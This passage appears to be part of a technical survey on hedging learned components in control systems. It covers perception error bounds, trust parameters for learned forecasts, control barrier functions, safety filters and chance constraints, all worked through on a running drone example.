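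In some systems, no controller can reduce Φ below a certain value. If a camera always reports the drone as 1 unit higher than it is, a stabilising controller settles where the reading is zero, which leaves the drone 1 unit too low. Φ is therefore at least 1 for the drone, and the theorem applies only if S is below 1. Every gain between 0 and 1 achieves Φ = 1, so replacing the LQG gain with the H-infinity gain does not help against this kind of error.

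### The test with camera images

Dean and colleagues tested the constrained design in simulation on two tasks, one using 64-by-64-pixel images of a blurry white circle and the other using 800-by-600-pixel dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In both, the controller moved a point in two dimensions by setting its acceleration, and the learned component supplied the point's position.

The circle task used a linear map from pixels to position. For the car, the researchers compared a small neural network, trained on about 30,000 images, with visual odometry that used about 200 reference images. They designed LQG and L1 controllers with and without the limit on Φ, and ran 200 simulations in the main experiments.

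The constrained controllers stayed near the training data, while the unconstrained ones drove the system away from it until perception and then control failed. This happened with both LQG and L1 control, even though L1 is a worst-case design. An error bound that does not depend on the state protects the system only in the region where the bound holds.

According to the poster, failures were less frequent with visual odometry than with the network, and Dean and colleagues relate this difference to the slopes of the two error maps. Visual odometry may break the theorem's smoothness assumption when it fails to match features, but the constrained controllers still behaved safely. These results support the mechanism behind the theorem, though the simulated vehicle had exactly the simple dynamics the designers assumed.

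### A tube around a path planned from images

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to nonlinear systems. It uses a pretrained vision network to turn each image into a few numbers that depend approximately linearly on the state, then fits a polynomial b(x) that should lie above the remaining error at each state x. The planner chooses the path, the feedback gains and the tube together, which Dean and colleagues' linear method does not do.

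Because b(x) varies over the state space, the planner favors places where the camera works well. In a simulated car park with a heavily obscured area, it planned a path around that area. The planner's weighted measure of tube size was 2,710 for this plan, compared with 3,410 for a plan that assumed perfect perception and calculated its tube afterwards.

Leeman and colleagues ran each controller from 15 starting states with 50 random sets of disturbances. The table gives the share of each controller's 750 runs that broke a constraint. The controller without margins also steered toward informative places but did not keep its path away from the limits.

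| Task | VISION-SLS | Plan assumes perfect perception | No safety margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving between light and dark areas | 0% | 9.87% | 12.27% |
| Car, overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.53% | 55.87% |
| Drone, onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid backflip, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The margins made the largest difference. Planning around perception errors helped in the first two tasks but not in the last two. This is unsurprising for the humanoid, because its measurement error had the same limit everywhere and no path offered better information. The drone's two plans had almost the same tube size, 3,120 and 3,130.

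The car violated constraints in 12 runs (1.6 per cent), although the tube is supposed to rule out violations altogether. That guarantee holds only if the error bound does, and the bound is an empirical fit, so errors outside it are one likely cause. On 500 random states, the bound covered 91.4 per cent of errors after calibration with 50 points and 99 per cent with 500 or 1,500. If errors outside the bound were independent, 99 per cent coverage per state would still let about a quarter of 30-step runs contain at least one. Far fewer runs broke a constraint, so the tube appears to absorb most of these errors.

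In a separate driving test with laser distance measurements, VISION-SLS was safe in every run, compared with the 93 per cent reported for an earlier method. The hardware evidence is weaker. A small wheeled robot completed three runs through an office without leaving its tube, but three successes would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were one in three.

Leeman and colleagues consider the bound most reliable near its calibration data, and propose recalibrating b(x) when the robot moves to a similar environment. Recalibration requires measurements from the new environment, so the hedge does not protect against a sudden shift. The method is also too slow to replan at every step, since planning the car's 4.5-second drive took 3.6 seconds.

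### Is worst-case design too conservative?

Dean calls robust control "notoriously conservative". One reason is that the small-gain condition uses the size of an error and ignores its direction. At the LQG gain, the drone is stable under w = −0.7x, which pushes it back towards the target, but the product of gains is 1.13, the same as for the destabilising error w = 0.7x. The theorem for learned perception has the same weakness. If the camera exaggerates the height so that e = 2x, SΦ is 2 and the theorem gives no guarantee, yet the loop is stable with a pole of −0.85.

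Dean and colleagues respond that, for some systems, no weaker condition on S and Φ would be enough. They consider loops in which a constant measurement error causes the largest deviation. For any such loop with SΦ equal to 1, they construct an error Jx with slope S that puts a pole of the loop at 1, so the state no longer returns to its target. Their example is a mass that an LQG controller pushes along a line, using a sensor whose position and velocity readings are both too low by a fixed fraction of the position.

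The drone with a camera belongs to this class. When S = 1, the error can be e = −x, which makes the camera read zero at every height. The controller then gets no information about where the drone is, so any disturbance makes the drone drift and no choice of gain will bring it back.

The proof shows that the condition is necessary when the designer knows only the slope bound. It does not show that a particular network makes the harmful error, or that the condition is necessary for every system. The design is conservative because the designer knows so little about the error, and more specific knowledge can make it less conservative. If flight data and physics both show that the drone's air model always errs towards the target, the LQG gain tolerates any constant slope down to −1.38, and the designer can avoid the 24 per cent increase that the H-infinity gain causes under white noise.

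## Limiting how far the controller trusts the learned component

The hedges so far all start from a statement about the error, such as its variance, its possible distributions or its largest size. A designer who cannot make such a statement can still limit how much the learned component influences the input. The controller blends the learned advice with a rule that does not need it, and gives the advice a weight λ, the trust parameter. At λ = 0 the controller ignores the advice, and at λ = 1 it follows the advice completely. (Some authors define λ the other way round, so that a smaller value means more trust.)

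### A forecast for the drone

In the running example, w is the push that the air model fails to predict. Suppose a second learned component forecasts this push one step ahead, and the forecast ŵ arrives before the controller chooses u. The controller then uses

u = −K(x + λŵ), with K = 0.618.

Without any input, the drone's next height error would be x + w. If the forecast is right, full trust corrects the same fraction of this sum as the LQG controller corrects of x. Let w be white noise with variance 1. Completing the square in the cost gives an average per step of

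0.618 + the average of (w − λŵ)².

This is 1.618 − 2λ + λ² when the forecast is right and 1.618 + 2λ + λ² when it has the right size but the wrong sign.

| Trust λ | Forecast right | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 1.618 |
| 0.5 | 0.868 | 2.868 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 4.618 |

The unhedged controller here trusts the forecast fully, since that is best when the forecast is right. Halving the trust raises the loss by 0.25 per step when the forecast is right and lowers it by 1.75 per step when the forecast is reversed, so it reduces the average loss if more than 12.5 per cent of flights have a reversed forecast. Ignoring the forecast beats full trust only above 25 per cent. If a share p of flights has a reversed forecast, the best fixed trust level λ is 1 − 2p, or zero once p reaches one half.

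A forecast ten times too large is worse than one with a reversed sign, with a cost of 81.6 per step at full trust and 16.6 at half trust. For any fixed λ above zero, the cost has no upper bound unless the forecasts are bounded.

### Consistency, robustness and the competitive ratio

This approach comes from the study of online algorithms, which have to make decisions before they see all of their input. The survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, covers its use in tasks such as caching and scheduling. An algorithm's competitive ratio is the largest possible ratio of its cost to the cost of an ideal algorithm that knows the whole future. Consistency is the ratio guaranteed when the advice is exact, and robustness is the ratio guaranteed however wrong the advice is. Lower is better for both.

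Under white noise of variance 1, an ideal controller given every future push in advance has an average cost of 0.447 per step. The drone's average cost is 1.618 when it ignores its forecasts, 3.62 times as high. For a drone that starts on target, this ratio is the same for every disturbance. No controller without forecasts can guarantee a lower ratio, because none has a lower average cost under white noise. With correct forecasts and full trust, the ratio falls to 1.38. It stays above 1 because the forecast covers only one step.

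A high H-infinity ratio (cost divided by disturbance energy) may only mean that the disturbance was hard for any controller to counter, whereas a high competitive ratio means that knowing the future would have greatly reduced the cost.

A controller can have good consistency and robustness and still make poor use of ordinary forecasts. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that follows its forecasts until their accumulated error passes a threshold and ignores them from then on. With a tiny threshold, it has perfect consistency and, over long runs, nearly the best robustness possible without forecasts, but it discards forecasts that are only slightly wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore list a third criterion, smoothness, which describes how the guaranteed ratio rises with the forecast error.

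### Learning the trust parameter from past errors

Li and colleagues study a linear system with quadratic cost whose controller receives a full list of forecasts at the start. An adversary may choose the disturbances. For a fixed λ they prove that the competitive ratio is at most

1 + 2‖H‖ · min{ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W̄/OPT }.

OPT is the ideal controller's cost, and ‖H‖ and C are constants of the system. The forecast error ε and the forecast size W̄ both give less weight to steps further ahead, because forecasts for those steps affect the current input less. With exact forecasts and λ = 1, the first expression is zero and the ratio is 1. The second expression does not contain ε, so it caps the ratio as long as the forecasts are bounded.

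The best λ depends on ε, which nobody knows in advance. Li and colleagues' self-tuning controller therefore chooses, at each step, the λ that would have minimised the cost so far. For the drone with its one-step forecast, this is

λ = Σ w ŵ / Σ ŵ²,

where the sums run over all past steps. It is the slope of a line through the origin fitted to the past pushes against their forecasts. A consistently reversed forecast gives a slope of −1, and a controller that could use it would do as well as with a correct forecast. But the theory keeps λ between 0 and 1, so the controller can only ignore such a forecast.

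If the forecast equals the true push plus independent noise of variance v, the slope λ settles at 1/(1 + v). The cost is 0.618 + v/(1 + v), which stays below 1.618 however noisy the forecast is. With v = 9, λ settles at 0.1 and the cost is 1.52, compared with 9.62 if the controller trusts the forecast fully.

The bound for the self-tuning controller has the same shape:

1 + 2‖H‖ · ε/(OPT + Cε) + a variation term.

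The middle part levels off as ε grows, whereas the cost under a fixed λ keeps rising. The variation term depends on how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time, and it is small when both change smoothly, as when a robot tracks a smooth path. For white noise it grows in proportion to the length of the run, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for the drone, although the method works well there on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight when the variation is high.

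The controller was tested on a simulated robot following an unknown path, on electric-vehicle charging, and on balancing a pole on a cart. The charging test included one day of real demand data, from 1 November 2018. For the first two tasks, the reported results are the worst of repeated runs. With a fixed trust parameter λ, the competitive ratio rose linearly with the forecast error, whereas the self-tuning controller performed close to the best fixed λ at each error level. On the pole task, it performed nearly as well as the best controllers for both small and large errors, even though it used a linear model of a nonlinear system.

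### Nonlinear systems with constraints

Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, extends the method to model predictive control of nonlinear systems with constraints. The learned component predicts the system's parameters for the next k steps, and the designer supplies safe nominal values for them. The planner uses λ times the prediction plus 1 − λ times the nominal value. Li proves that a feasible plan always exists, but the proof assumes that any input that satisfies the constraints for one permitted parameter value satisfies them for all. The designer therefore still needs a worst-case set, even though the blending uses no error model.

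The controller can score a k-step prediction only after k steps have passed. Each update therefore starts from the value of λ used k steps earlier and moves it in the direction that would have reduced the error of the blend made then. In effect, the controller runs k separate learners, each updated once every k steps.

Let a be the total squared error of the predictions and b that of the nominal values, both weighted towards the near future. Li's bound on the competitive ratio is 1 + 2√ζ + ζ, where ζ is proportional to

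ab/(a + b) + a planning-horizon term + a learning term,

divided by the ideal cost. The first term is zero for perfect predictions and never exceeds b. The horizon term reflects everything beyond the next k steps, and the learning term grows only with the square root of the run's length.

The formula ab/(a + b) is too low when both errors are in the same direction. If the prediction is off by 1 and the nominal value by 3 in the same direction, no blend has a squared error below 1, but the formula gives (1 × 9)/(1 + 9) = 0.9. The smaller of a and b is always a valid replacement, and it is at most twice as large as the formula's value, so the guarantee keeps the same form.

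For nonlinear systems, Li proves only this upper bound. For linear systems with quadratic cost, he removes the variation term and proves a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to constant factors, provided that the inputs can move every state directly and disturbances are frequent enough. He states the lower bound for any policy, but his proof starts from the cost of a controller with a fixed λ. As written, the proof does not cover, for example, a controller that ignores the forecasts and estimates a constant disturbance from its own measurements.

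In one simulation, a robot tracked a path for 200 steps with k = 5. The predictions were exact except in the middle third, when Li added a large error to those issued at two of every five steps. The ordinary predictive controller became unstable. The adaptive controller's λ dropped to nearly zero, and its normalised total cost of 22.9 was the lowest of the four controllers, which included LQR and the earlier self-tuning method. But this attack was unusually easy to learn, and an irregular one would be a harder test. The attack repeated every five steps, as did the turns of the five learners, so under Li's update rule two learners received only corrupted predictions during the attack and the other three received only clean ones.

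The same idea works with more than two sources of advice. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) describes a controller that learns several predictors of a moving target and updates the probability of using each one. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) instead blends the outputs of policies trained in a simulator, with weights that depend on recent prediction errors. The paper warns that its guarantee on those errors does not imply that the control loop is stable.

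### Why a mixture of two stable policies can be unstable

Blending two whole policies changes the feedback −Kx, but scaling a forecast does not, so scaling cannot destabilise the drone as long as the forecast does not depend on the drone's state.

Suppose a drone has a height error x₁ and a sideways error x₂, and the controller can change each directly. Policy A moves the drone from (x₁, x₂) to (4x₂, 0), and policy B moves it to (0, 4x₁). Either policy alone removes all error within two steps. An equal mixture moves the drone to (2x₂, 2x₁), which doubles the error at every step. Under policy A the sideways error feeds into the height error, and under policy B the height error feeds into the sideways error. Only in the mixture does each error feed the other, so the error can keep growing. The mixture is unstable for any mixing weight λ between 0.07 and 0.93.

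Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, prove that such cases exist for almost every starting policy. If a system has at least two states and the inputs can move all of them directly, then for any λ strictly between 0 and 1 and any linear policy that does not remove all error in one step, there is a second, stabilising policy that makes the mixture unstable. In the running example, which has a single state, mixing two stabilising linear policies always gives a stable policy, because the mixture's pole is a weighted average of their poles, which both lie between −1 and 1.

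To fix this, they start λ at 1 and only let it decrease. At each step it falls by at least a fixed amount α, or by more depending on the observed errors, until the state reaches its target or λ reaches zero. Once λ is zero, the model-based controller runs alone, so the unstable mixture lasts only for a limited time. The state may grow during that time, but afterwards it shrinks exponentially.

This guarantee requires that the model-based controller can tolerate the dynamics its model leaves out. For the drone with the LQG gain, these unmodelled dynamics may change by at most 0.382 per unit of change in the state and input. The error of 0.7x exceeds this limit and destabilises LQG, so handing control back to LQG would not help.

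The bound on the competitive ratio also requires the learned policy to be close to ideal. For the drone, the policy's control input must differ from the ideal input by less than 0.19|x|. The guarantee for the linear forecasting problem has no such condition.

The theory also assumes no outside noise, so the state can settle while λ is still positive. A drone's state in gusty air never settles exactly, so with α = 0.01 the learned policy would lose all influence within 100 steps, however good it was.

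To test a real distribution shift, the researchers trained a policy for electric-vehicle charging on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic and tested it on days before and after people began working from home. The adaptive controller matched the learned policy on the earlier days. On the later days its average reward was 1,951.2, 27 per cent higher than the 1,540.3 for the learned policy alone. On the cart and pole, the adaptive controller stabilised the system from large starting angles at which two of the four learned policies failed, although its model had errors of about 50 per cent in mass and length.

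Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, note that this earlier work gives no theoretical basis for choosing λ. Their algorithm keeps the input within a permitted distance of a robust policy's choice. When the learned policy supplies only a suggested input, the loss of consistency is proportional to 1 − λ and the loss of robustness to λ, and they prove that the algorithm cannot do better on both at once. If the policy also supplies its Q-values, which estimate the total future cost of each possible input, the algorithm can check these predictions against the costs that follow, and this largely removes the trade-off. The algorithm then approaches the ideal cost when the policy is near-optimal and otherwise stays close to the robust policy's guarantee over long runs.

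### When past accuracy is misleading

An online method can lower λ only after an error has affected the drone. Suppose each push is +1 or −1 at random, and the forecasts are correct for 100 steps and then reversed. The self-tuning formula starts the reversed period with λ = 1. λ is still 0.5 after 33 reversed steps, and it reaches zero after 100. Compared with ignoring the forecasts, using them lowers the drone's cost by 100 units during the first 100 steps and raises it by about 100 units during the next 100, which cancels the gain.

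A shorter memory speeds up the response. If the formula uses only the last ten steps, λ reaches zero after five reversed forecasts, and the extra cost is 8.2 units. But an estimate from ten steps is less accurate in normal operation. With Gaussian pushes and forecast noise of variance 1, this inaccuracy adds about 0.06 to the cost per step, compared with 0.005 for a memory of 100 steps.

No memory length protects against the first bad forecast. If the air is still and the forecast is off by 10 units, full trust causes a loss of 100 units in a single step. Over a long run, that loss hardly affects the average, and therefore the competitive ratio, but the error can still crash the drone. An attacker can also supply accurate forecasts until λ is high and then send a false one.

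A limit on the forecast's size works without any learning. Suppose the controller fully trusts its forecasts but caps their size at 1 unit. With Gaussian pushes of variance 1, the cap raises the cost by 0.15 per step when the forecasts are right, and keeps the average cost below 4.3 per step whatever the forecasts are. An adaptive λ can then handle slower changes in accuracy, and a separate test can trigger a complete switch to a fallback.

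## Adding safety constraints to the hedge

A hedge that minimises a cost can still let a single large error crash a drone, because the cost is summed over many steps. Suppose the drone in the running example flies under a ceiling 4 units above its target, so x must not exceed 4. If w is white noise with variance 1, the LQG controller breaks this limit about once in 9,000 steps, and the H-infinity gain of 1 about once in 32,000. The H-infinity guarantee holds even when the drone hits the ceiling. An error of 4.5 sends the drone through the ceiling and adds 2 × 4.5² = 40.5 to the cost, which is exactly as much as the guarantee permits and averages 0.004 per step over 10,000 steps.

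L1 and tube designs limit the peak only for controllers built with those methods, whereas a learned policy can propose any input. Many designers therefore put the constraints in a separate layer, called a safety filter, which changes a proposed input only as much as needed to satisfy them.

### Control barrier functions

Checking only that the next state is within the limit does not prevent later violations. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes "irrecoverable" states, which are safe now but lead to a violation whatever the controller does later. Suppose a drone is 2 units below its ceiling, rising at 2 units per step, and can lose only 0.5 of that speed per step. After one step of full braking, it has risen 1.5 units and is still below the ceiling, but it will rise at least another 1.5 units before it can stop.

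A control barrier function makes a one-step check sufficient. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. At every safe state, some permitted input must satisfy

rate of change of h + γh(x) ≥ 0,

where γ is a positive number. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h shrinks no faster than an exponential decay and never becomes negative. For the drone with momentum, the distance to the ceiling fails this test, so h has to account for the braking distance as well.

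An error of size at most r in the learned model's prediction f̂(x, u) can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h(x)‖ r, where ‖∇h(x)‖ is the steepest slope of h at x. The robust condition reserves that amount:

∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

At each step, the filter then picks the input with the smallest squared distance from the proposed input, among all inputs that meet the condition. If the input enters the model linearly, this is a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve quickly. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the solution when there is one constraint and no input limits. A proposal that meets the condition passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves it in the direction that raises h fastest, just far enough to meet the condition.

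The safe set can also be defined by the training data. Kang does this with a Lyapunov density model, which assigns each state and action the lowest data density the system will later have to pass through, even if it acts to keep the density as high as possible. A controller that keeps this value above a threshold avoids both unfamiliar states and states that inevitably lead to them. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, too low a threshold let the controller exploit model errors, which made the robot fall over, while too high a threshold made it stand still. The density model is also learned, so its errors weaken the guarantee that the system will stay near the training data.

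### The filter on the drone

For a system that moves in steps, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use the condition

h(predicted next state) − r ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

With h(x) = 4 − x and a predicted next height of x + u, this becomes

u ≤ γ(4 − x) − r.

At x = 3, with γ = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the filter allows u ≤ 0.2. The LQG controller would output −1.85 there, so the filter doesn't change it. The filter doesn't worsen performance on such a flight, but it also does nothing to prevent the ceiling hits caused by large random errors.

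The filter matters when a learned component commands a climb. Suppose a learned policy in an unfamiliar state keeps outputting u = 1. If the true error is a constant 0.3, the filtered drone rises from 3 to 3.5, 3.75 and 3.875, approaching the ceiling without crossing it. If the true error is 0.8, the drone rises to 4.0, 4.5 and 4.75, crossing the ceiling and settling at 5.

For any errors up to W, with W above r, the condition gives

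h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) − (W − r).

A drone that starts inside the limit can therefore exceed it by at most (W − r)/γ, which is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1 here. The violation grows in proportion to the excess error. The table gives the height where the drone settles while the policy keeps pushing it upwards.

| Margin r | No error | Error of 0.3 | Error of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
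| 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

This hedge wastes space when the model is accurate. A margin of 0.3 keeps the drone 0.6 units below the ceiling, and a margin of 0.8 keeps it 1.6 units below. A larger γ reduces both the wasted space and the worst violation, but it also lets the drone approach the ceiling faster, which leaves a heavy drone less time to brake.

Control theorists call this kind of guarantee input-to-state safety. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defines it to mean that a disturbance may push the system out of the original safe set but not out of a slightly larger one, whose size depends on the disturbance. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) requires the larger set to grow steadily with the disturbance and to equal the original when there is no disturbance. *Safety-Critical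 Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the idea to disturbances in a humanoid robot's inputs. Even a small violation can cause a collision if the limit is a solid ceiling, so the designer should set the limit in h some distance inside the physical one.

### Planning a way out

A suitable h is hard to find for complicated systems. A predictive safety filter searches for an explicit safe trajectory instead. It accepts a proposed input if the system could then follow such a trajectory to a region where a trusted controller can keep it indefinitely. Otherwise, the filter searches for the nearest input that makes this possible.

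In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combine this idea with barrier functions. They simulate a backup controller for a fixed time T from the current state, and count that state as safe if the whole trajectory stays within the limits and ends in the backup region. This suits a Segway, which has to roll forwards under its rider before it can lean back and brake.

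A computer can check the backup trajectory only at separate moments, so Cosner and colleagues add a margin for the gaps between checks. If h is a distance, the margin is half the time between checks multiplied by the highest speed. At 1 metre per second with a check every 0.2 seconds, the margin is 0.1 metres. *SAFTER* (2026) filters the commands of a four-legged robot, but its theorem does not cover these gaps or the tenth of a second between filter updates.

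A learned policy may also propose a distribution of trajectories. If it is equally likely to pass a tree on the left or the right, the average trajectory hits the tree, so distance from the average is a poor measure of how much a filter changes the policy's output. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) chooses the safe trajectory with the highest probability density under the policy. This choice follows from minimising the KL divergence of the filter's output from the policy's distribution, which penalises trajectories that the policy would rarely choose. Minimising the opposite divergence would favour an output that covers both routes.

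In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) address the case where the error distribution is unknown. They reduce the planning problem to choosing one number, the time at which the backup policy takes over from the ordinary one. For each candidate time, they estimate the probability of failure from sampled runs and compare it with a threshold that allows for a Wasserstein distance between the sampled and true distributions. They tested the method on models of a simple vehicle, a racing car and a fighter jet.

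### Errors in the measurement

All these filters need to know the state. If a learned perception component supplies an estimate x̂ with an error of at most ε, the filter has to meet its condition at every state within ε of x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace this with a single sufficient condition at the estimate:

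predicted rate of change of h + γh(x̂) ≥ ε (L₁ + L₂‖u‖).

L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the terms on the left change with the state. The margin grows with the input because, in many systems, the effect of an input on h depends on the state, which the controller does not know exactly. The extra term turns the quadratic programme into a cone programme, which is still convex and fast to solve.

For the drone, L₂ is zero and L₁ is γ, so the measurement error simply lowers the ceiling by ε:

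u ≤ γ(4 − x̂ − ε) − r.

With ε = 0.4, a reading of 3 allows no climb. If the sensor reads low by more than ε, the extra violation equals the excess. An excess error in the dynamics adds twice as much violation, since γ is 0.5.

Cosner and colleagues tested the method on a Segway that had to stay within 2 metres of its starting point while its driver commanded a speed of 1 metre per second. A camera system estimated the position, and they set ε = 0.4 metres after comparing its estimates with motion capture. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. The measurement-robust filter kept both within the limit, and the onboard computer solved its optimisation programme 250 times a second. In an earlier simulation with a constant error of −0.4 metres, the ordinary filter failed after 3 seconds.

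The Segway results demonstrate the mechanism but give no failure rate, because the published comparison covers only one scenario. Cosner and colleagues also set some of the slope limits to the steepest slope among sampled states, so those limits may be too low.

### Chance constraints under an unknown distribution

If errors have no firm upper limit, the designer can use a chance constraint, which has to hold only with a chosen high probability. Suppose the drone's error is Gaussian with zero mean and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the designer accepts a 1 per cent risk of hitting the ceiling at each step. The planned height x + u must then stay below 4 − 2.33 × 0.3 = 3.30, which is an ordinary constraint on the plan. Over 100 independent steps with a 1 per cent risk each, the chance of at least one hit is 63 per cent.

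Under distribution shift, the true risk can exceed the planned one. Wolf and McMahon (2026), in *Relative Entropy-Bounded Ambiguous Chance Constraints for Robust Planning in Nonlinear Systems*, bound it with the duality behind the risk-sensitive cost, using a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the design model gives a risk of p and the true distribution lies within a KL divergence R of it, then

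true risk ≤ min over λ > 0 of (1/λ) { log(1 − p + p e^λ) + R }.

For p = 1 per cent and R = 0.02, the bound is 3.6 per cent, compared with 11 per cent from Pinsker's inequality. To keep the true risk within 1 per cent, the drone's designer has to plan for a risk of 0.05 per cent, which lowers the height limit from 3.30 to 3.02.

The bound weakens quickly as R grows. A planned risk of 1 per cent may be as high as 8 per cent at R = 0.1 and 36 per cent at R = 1. Above R = 4.6 the bound is 100 per cent, so it no longer limits the risk.

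Wolf and McMahon also estimate R. They show that it grows at a rate of at most half the mean squared model error divided by the noise intensity. A given model error therefore matters less in a noisier system. The calculation requires an upper limit on the squared model error, which they set by a rule of thumb.

They tested the bound on a simulated spacecraft that had to stay at least 100 kilometres from another craft near the Moon. In 4,000 simulated flights, the Gaussian model underestimated the collision risk near the end of the flight. The bound stayed above the simulated risk throughout but was conservative.

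*Approximate Relative Entropy Constraints for Nonlinear Covariance Steering Under Distribution Ambiguity* (2026), also by Wolf and McMahon, builds the estimate of R into the controller's design so that it keeps the true distribution close to the assumed one. In 2,500 simulated transfers between two lunar orbits, the standard design left many end points outside the region that should have contained 99 per cent of them. Limiting R to 100, 10, 1 and then 0.1 made the results progressively more consistent with the design, but tighter limits generally needed more control effort. The two largest limits are far too loose to guarantee a bound on collision risk, although a limit of 100 already improved the spread of the end points.

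Both papers assume that the nonlinear equations of motion are exact, so R covers only the error from approximating them with linear ones. With a learned model, R would also have to cover the model's error, which the designer can bound only from data.

### Where filters and hedges interfere

A designer who adds a filter to a hedged controller may count the same error twice. Suppose a tube planner with K = 1 already keeps the drone's path below 3.5 to allow for errors of up to 0.5. A filter with r = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 permits no climb above 3.0, so it overrides a safe plan. If the designer also gives the filter the planner's limit of 3.5 instead of the real ceiling, the drone ends up at 2.5 when the model is accurate. In the logs, the filter intervenes often, yet the drone stays well below the ceiling even when errors are largest.

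The remedy is to assign each error to one layer. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), an adaptive controller compensates for the difference between the real system and a reference model. The safety filter acts on the reference model and reserves a margin for the remaining mismatch.

A filter can also undo a hedge. While the filter sets the drone's input, the closed-loop pole is 1 − γ = 0.5, whatever gain the designer chose. The H-infinity gain tolerates an error of 0.7x, but the filter's feedback tolerates only errors with slopes below 0.5. The drone therefore loses protection near the ceiling that it had elsewhere. Autenrieb and colleagues derive the same effect for general linear systems and warn that it can compromise an aircraft controller's stability margins.

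They also warn of integrator windup. Many controllers add up past tracking errors to remove a constant bias. If the filter holds the system 1 unit short of its target for 50 steps, a controller with an integral gain of 0.1 builds up 5 units of extra input, which reaches the system once the filter stops intervening. In the logs, windup appears as a growing gap between the proposed and applied inputs, followed by an overshoot. Engineers can stop the sum from growing while the filter is active. Autenrieb and colleagues instead filter the target that the controller receives, which leaves its feedback intact. This prevented violations during aggressive manoeuvres in their missile simulations, but the filter needs a good model of the whole closed loop.

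Input limits can leave the filter with no solution. If the motors allow only |u| ≤ 1, the drone can meet its condition up to a height of 5.4 with r = 0.3, but only up to 3.6 with r = 1.2. The more cautious margin makes the programme infeasible at some heights below the ceiling, because motors limited to 1 cannot hold the drone against a steady push of 1.2.

Designers often add a slack variable, which allows the condition to be violated at a heavy penalty, so that the programme always returns an input. At x = 4 with r = 1.2, the filter would apply u = −1 and record a slack of 0.2. Positive slack in the logs means the guarantee did not hold at that step, even if the drone stayed below the ceiling. The designer can then fit stronger motors, start braking earlier or justify a smaller margin.

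To set the margin, Trakas and colleagues log the barrier loss, the amount by which h falls below its predicted value. On the flight with an error of 0.8, the drone has only just reached the ceiling at the first step, but the loss is already 0.8, well above the margin of 0.3. Their controller starts with a large margin and lowers it once enough losses have stayed small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that each change of margin can change the errors, because it alters where the system goes.

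The barrier loss doesn't help if the filter and the controller share a faulty sensor. If a camera always reads 1 unit too low, the predicted and measured heights are wrong by the same amount, so the loss stays at zero while the drone flies into the ceiling. *SAFTER* has a related limitation, since its certificate covers only obstacles in the current laser scan, not hidden objects or arbitrary sensor noise.

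Designers can give the filter a separate sensor or at least record one for comparison. The Segway's wheel encoders closely matched the motion-capture position on short runs, so they could reveal the camera's error. In a log of both sensors, h stays positive when calculated from the camera but becomes negative when calculated from the encoders.

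## Shift that the controller causes by its own actions

The margin in a drone's safety filter is based on errors logged on earlier flights, but it also changes how the drone flies later. A larger margin makes the drone brake earlier and harder, which takes it to different heights and speeds, where the learned model's error may differ. The error that the margin has to cover therefore depends on the margin itself.

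Split conformal prediction assumes that the calibration runs and the later runs come from the same process. Building the new bound into the controller violates this assumption, even if the weather, the machine and the learned component stay the same.

### A margin that drives the system out

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which a single calibration makes a safe system fail on every run. The learned model is ẋ = u, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, but the true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and each run starts at a random x between 0 and 1. Throughout the safe set, the true system moves opposite to the model's prediction, and the model's error is (2 + x)|u|.

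The calibration runs use a constant input of −0.3 for 2 units of time. The model predicts that x will fall, but it rises, so every run is safe. The largest error in a run lies between 0.85 and 1.39, and 90 per cent of runs stay below 1.34. The designer therefore sets the margin r to 1.34. With γ = 0.5, the robust barrier condition becomes

u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x.

At x = 0 the filter requires an input of at least 1.34. This input pushes the state out of the safe set, although the model predicts that it will push the state back in. The model's error there is at least 2 × 1.34 = 2.68, twice the calibrated margin. In every run, the error exceeds the margin from the start, and the state leaves the safe set within 0.64 units of time.

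A larger margin only makes the system leave the safe set faster. At x = 0, any margin r causes an error of at least 2r, so no positive margin can cover the error it causes. With a margin of zero, the filtered input would never be positive inside the safe set, and the system would stay safe.

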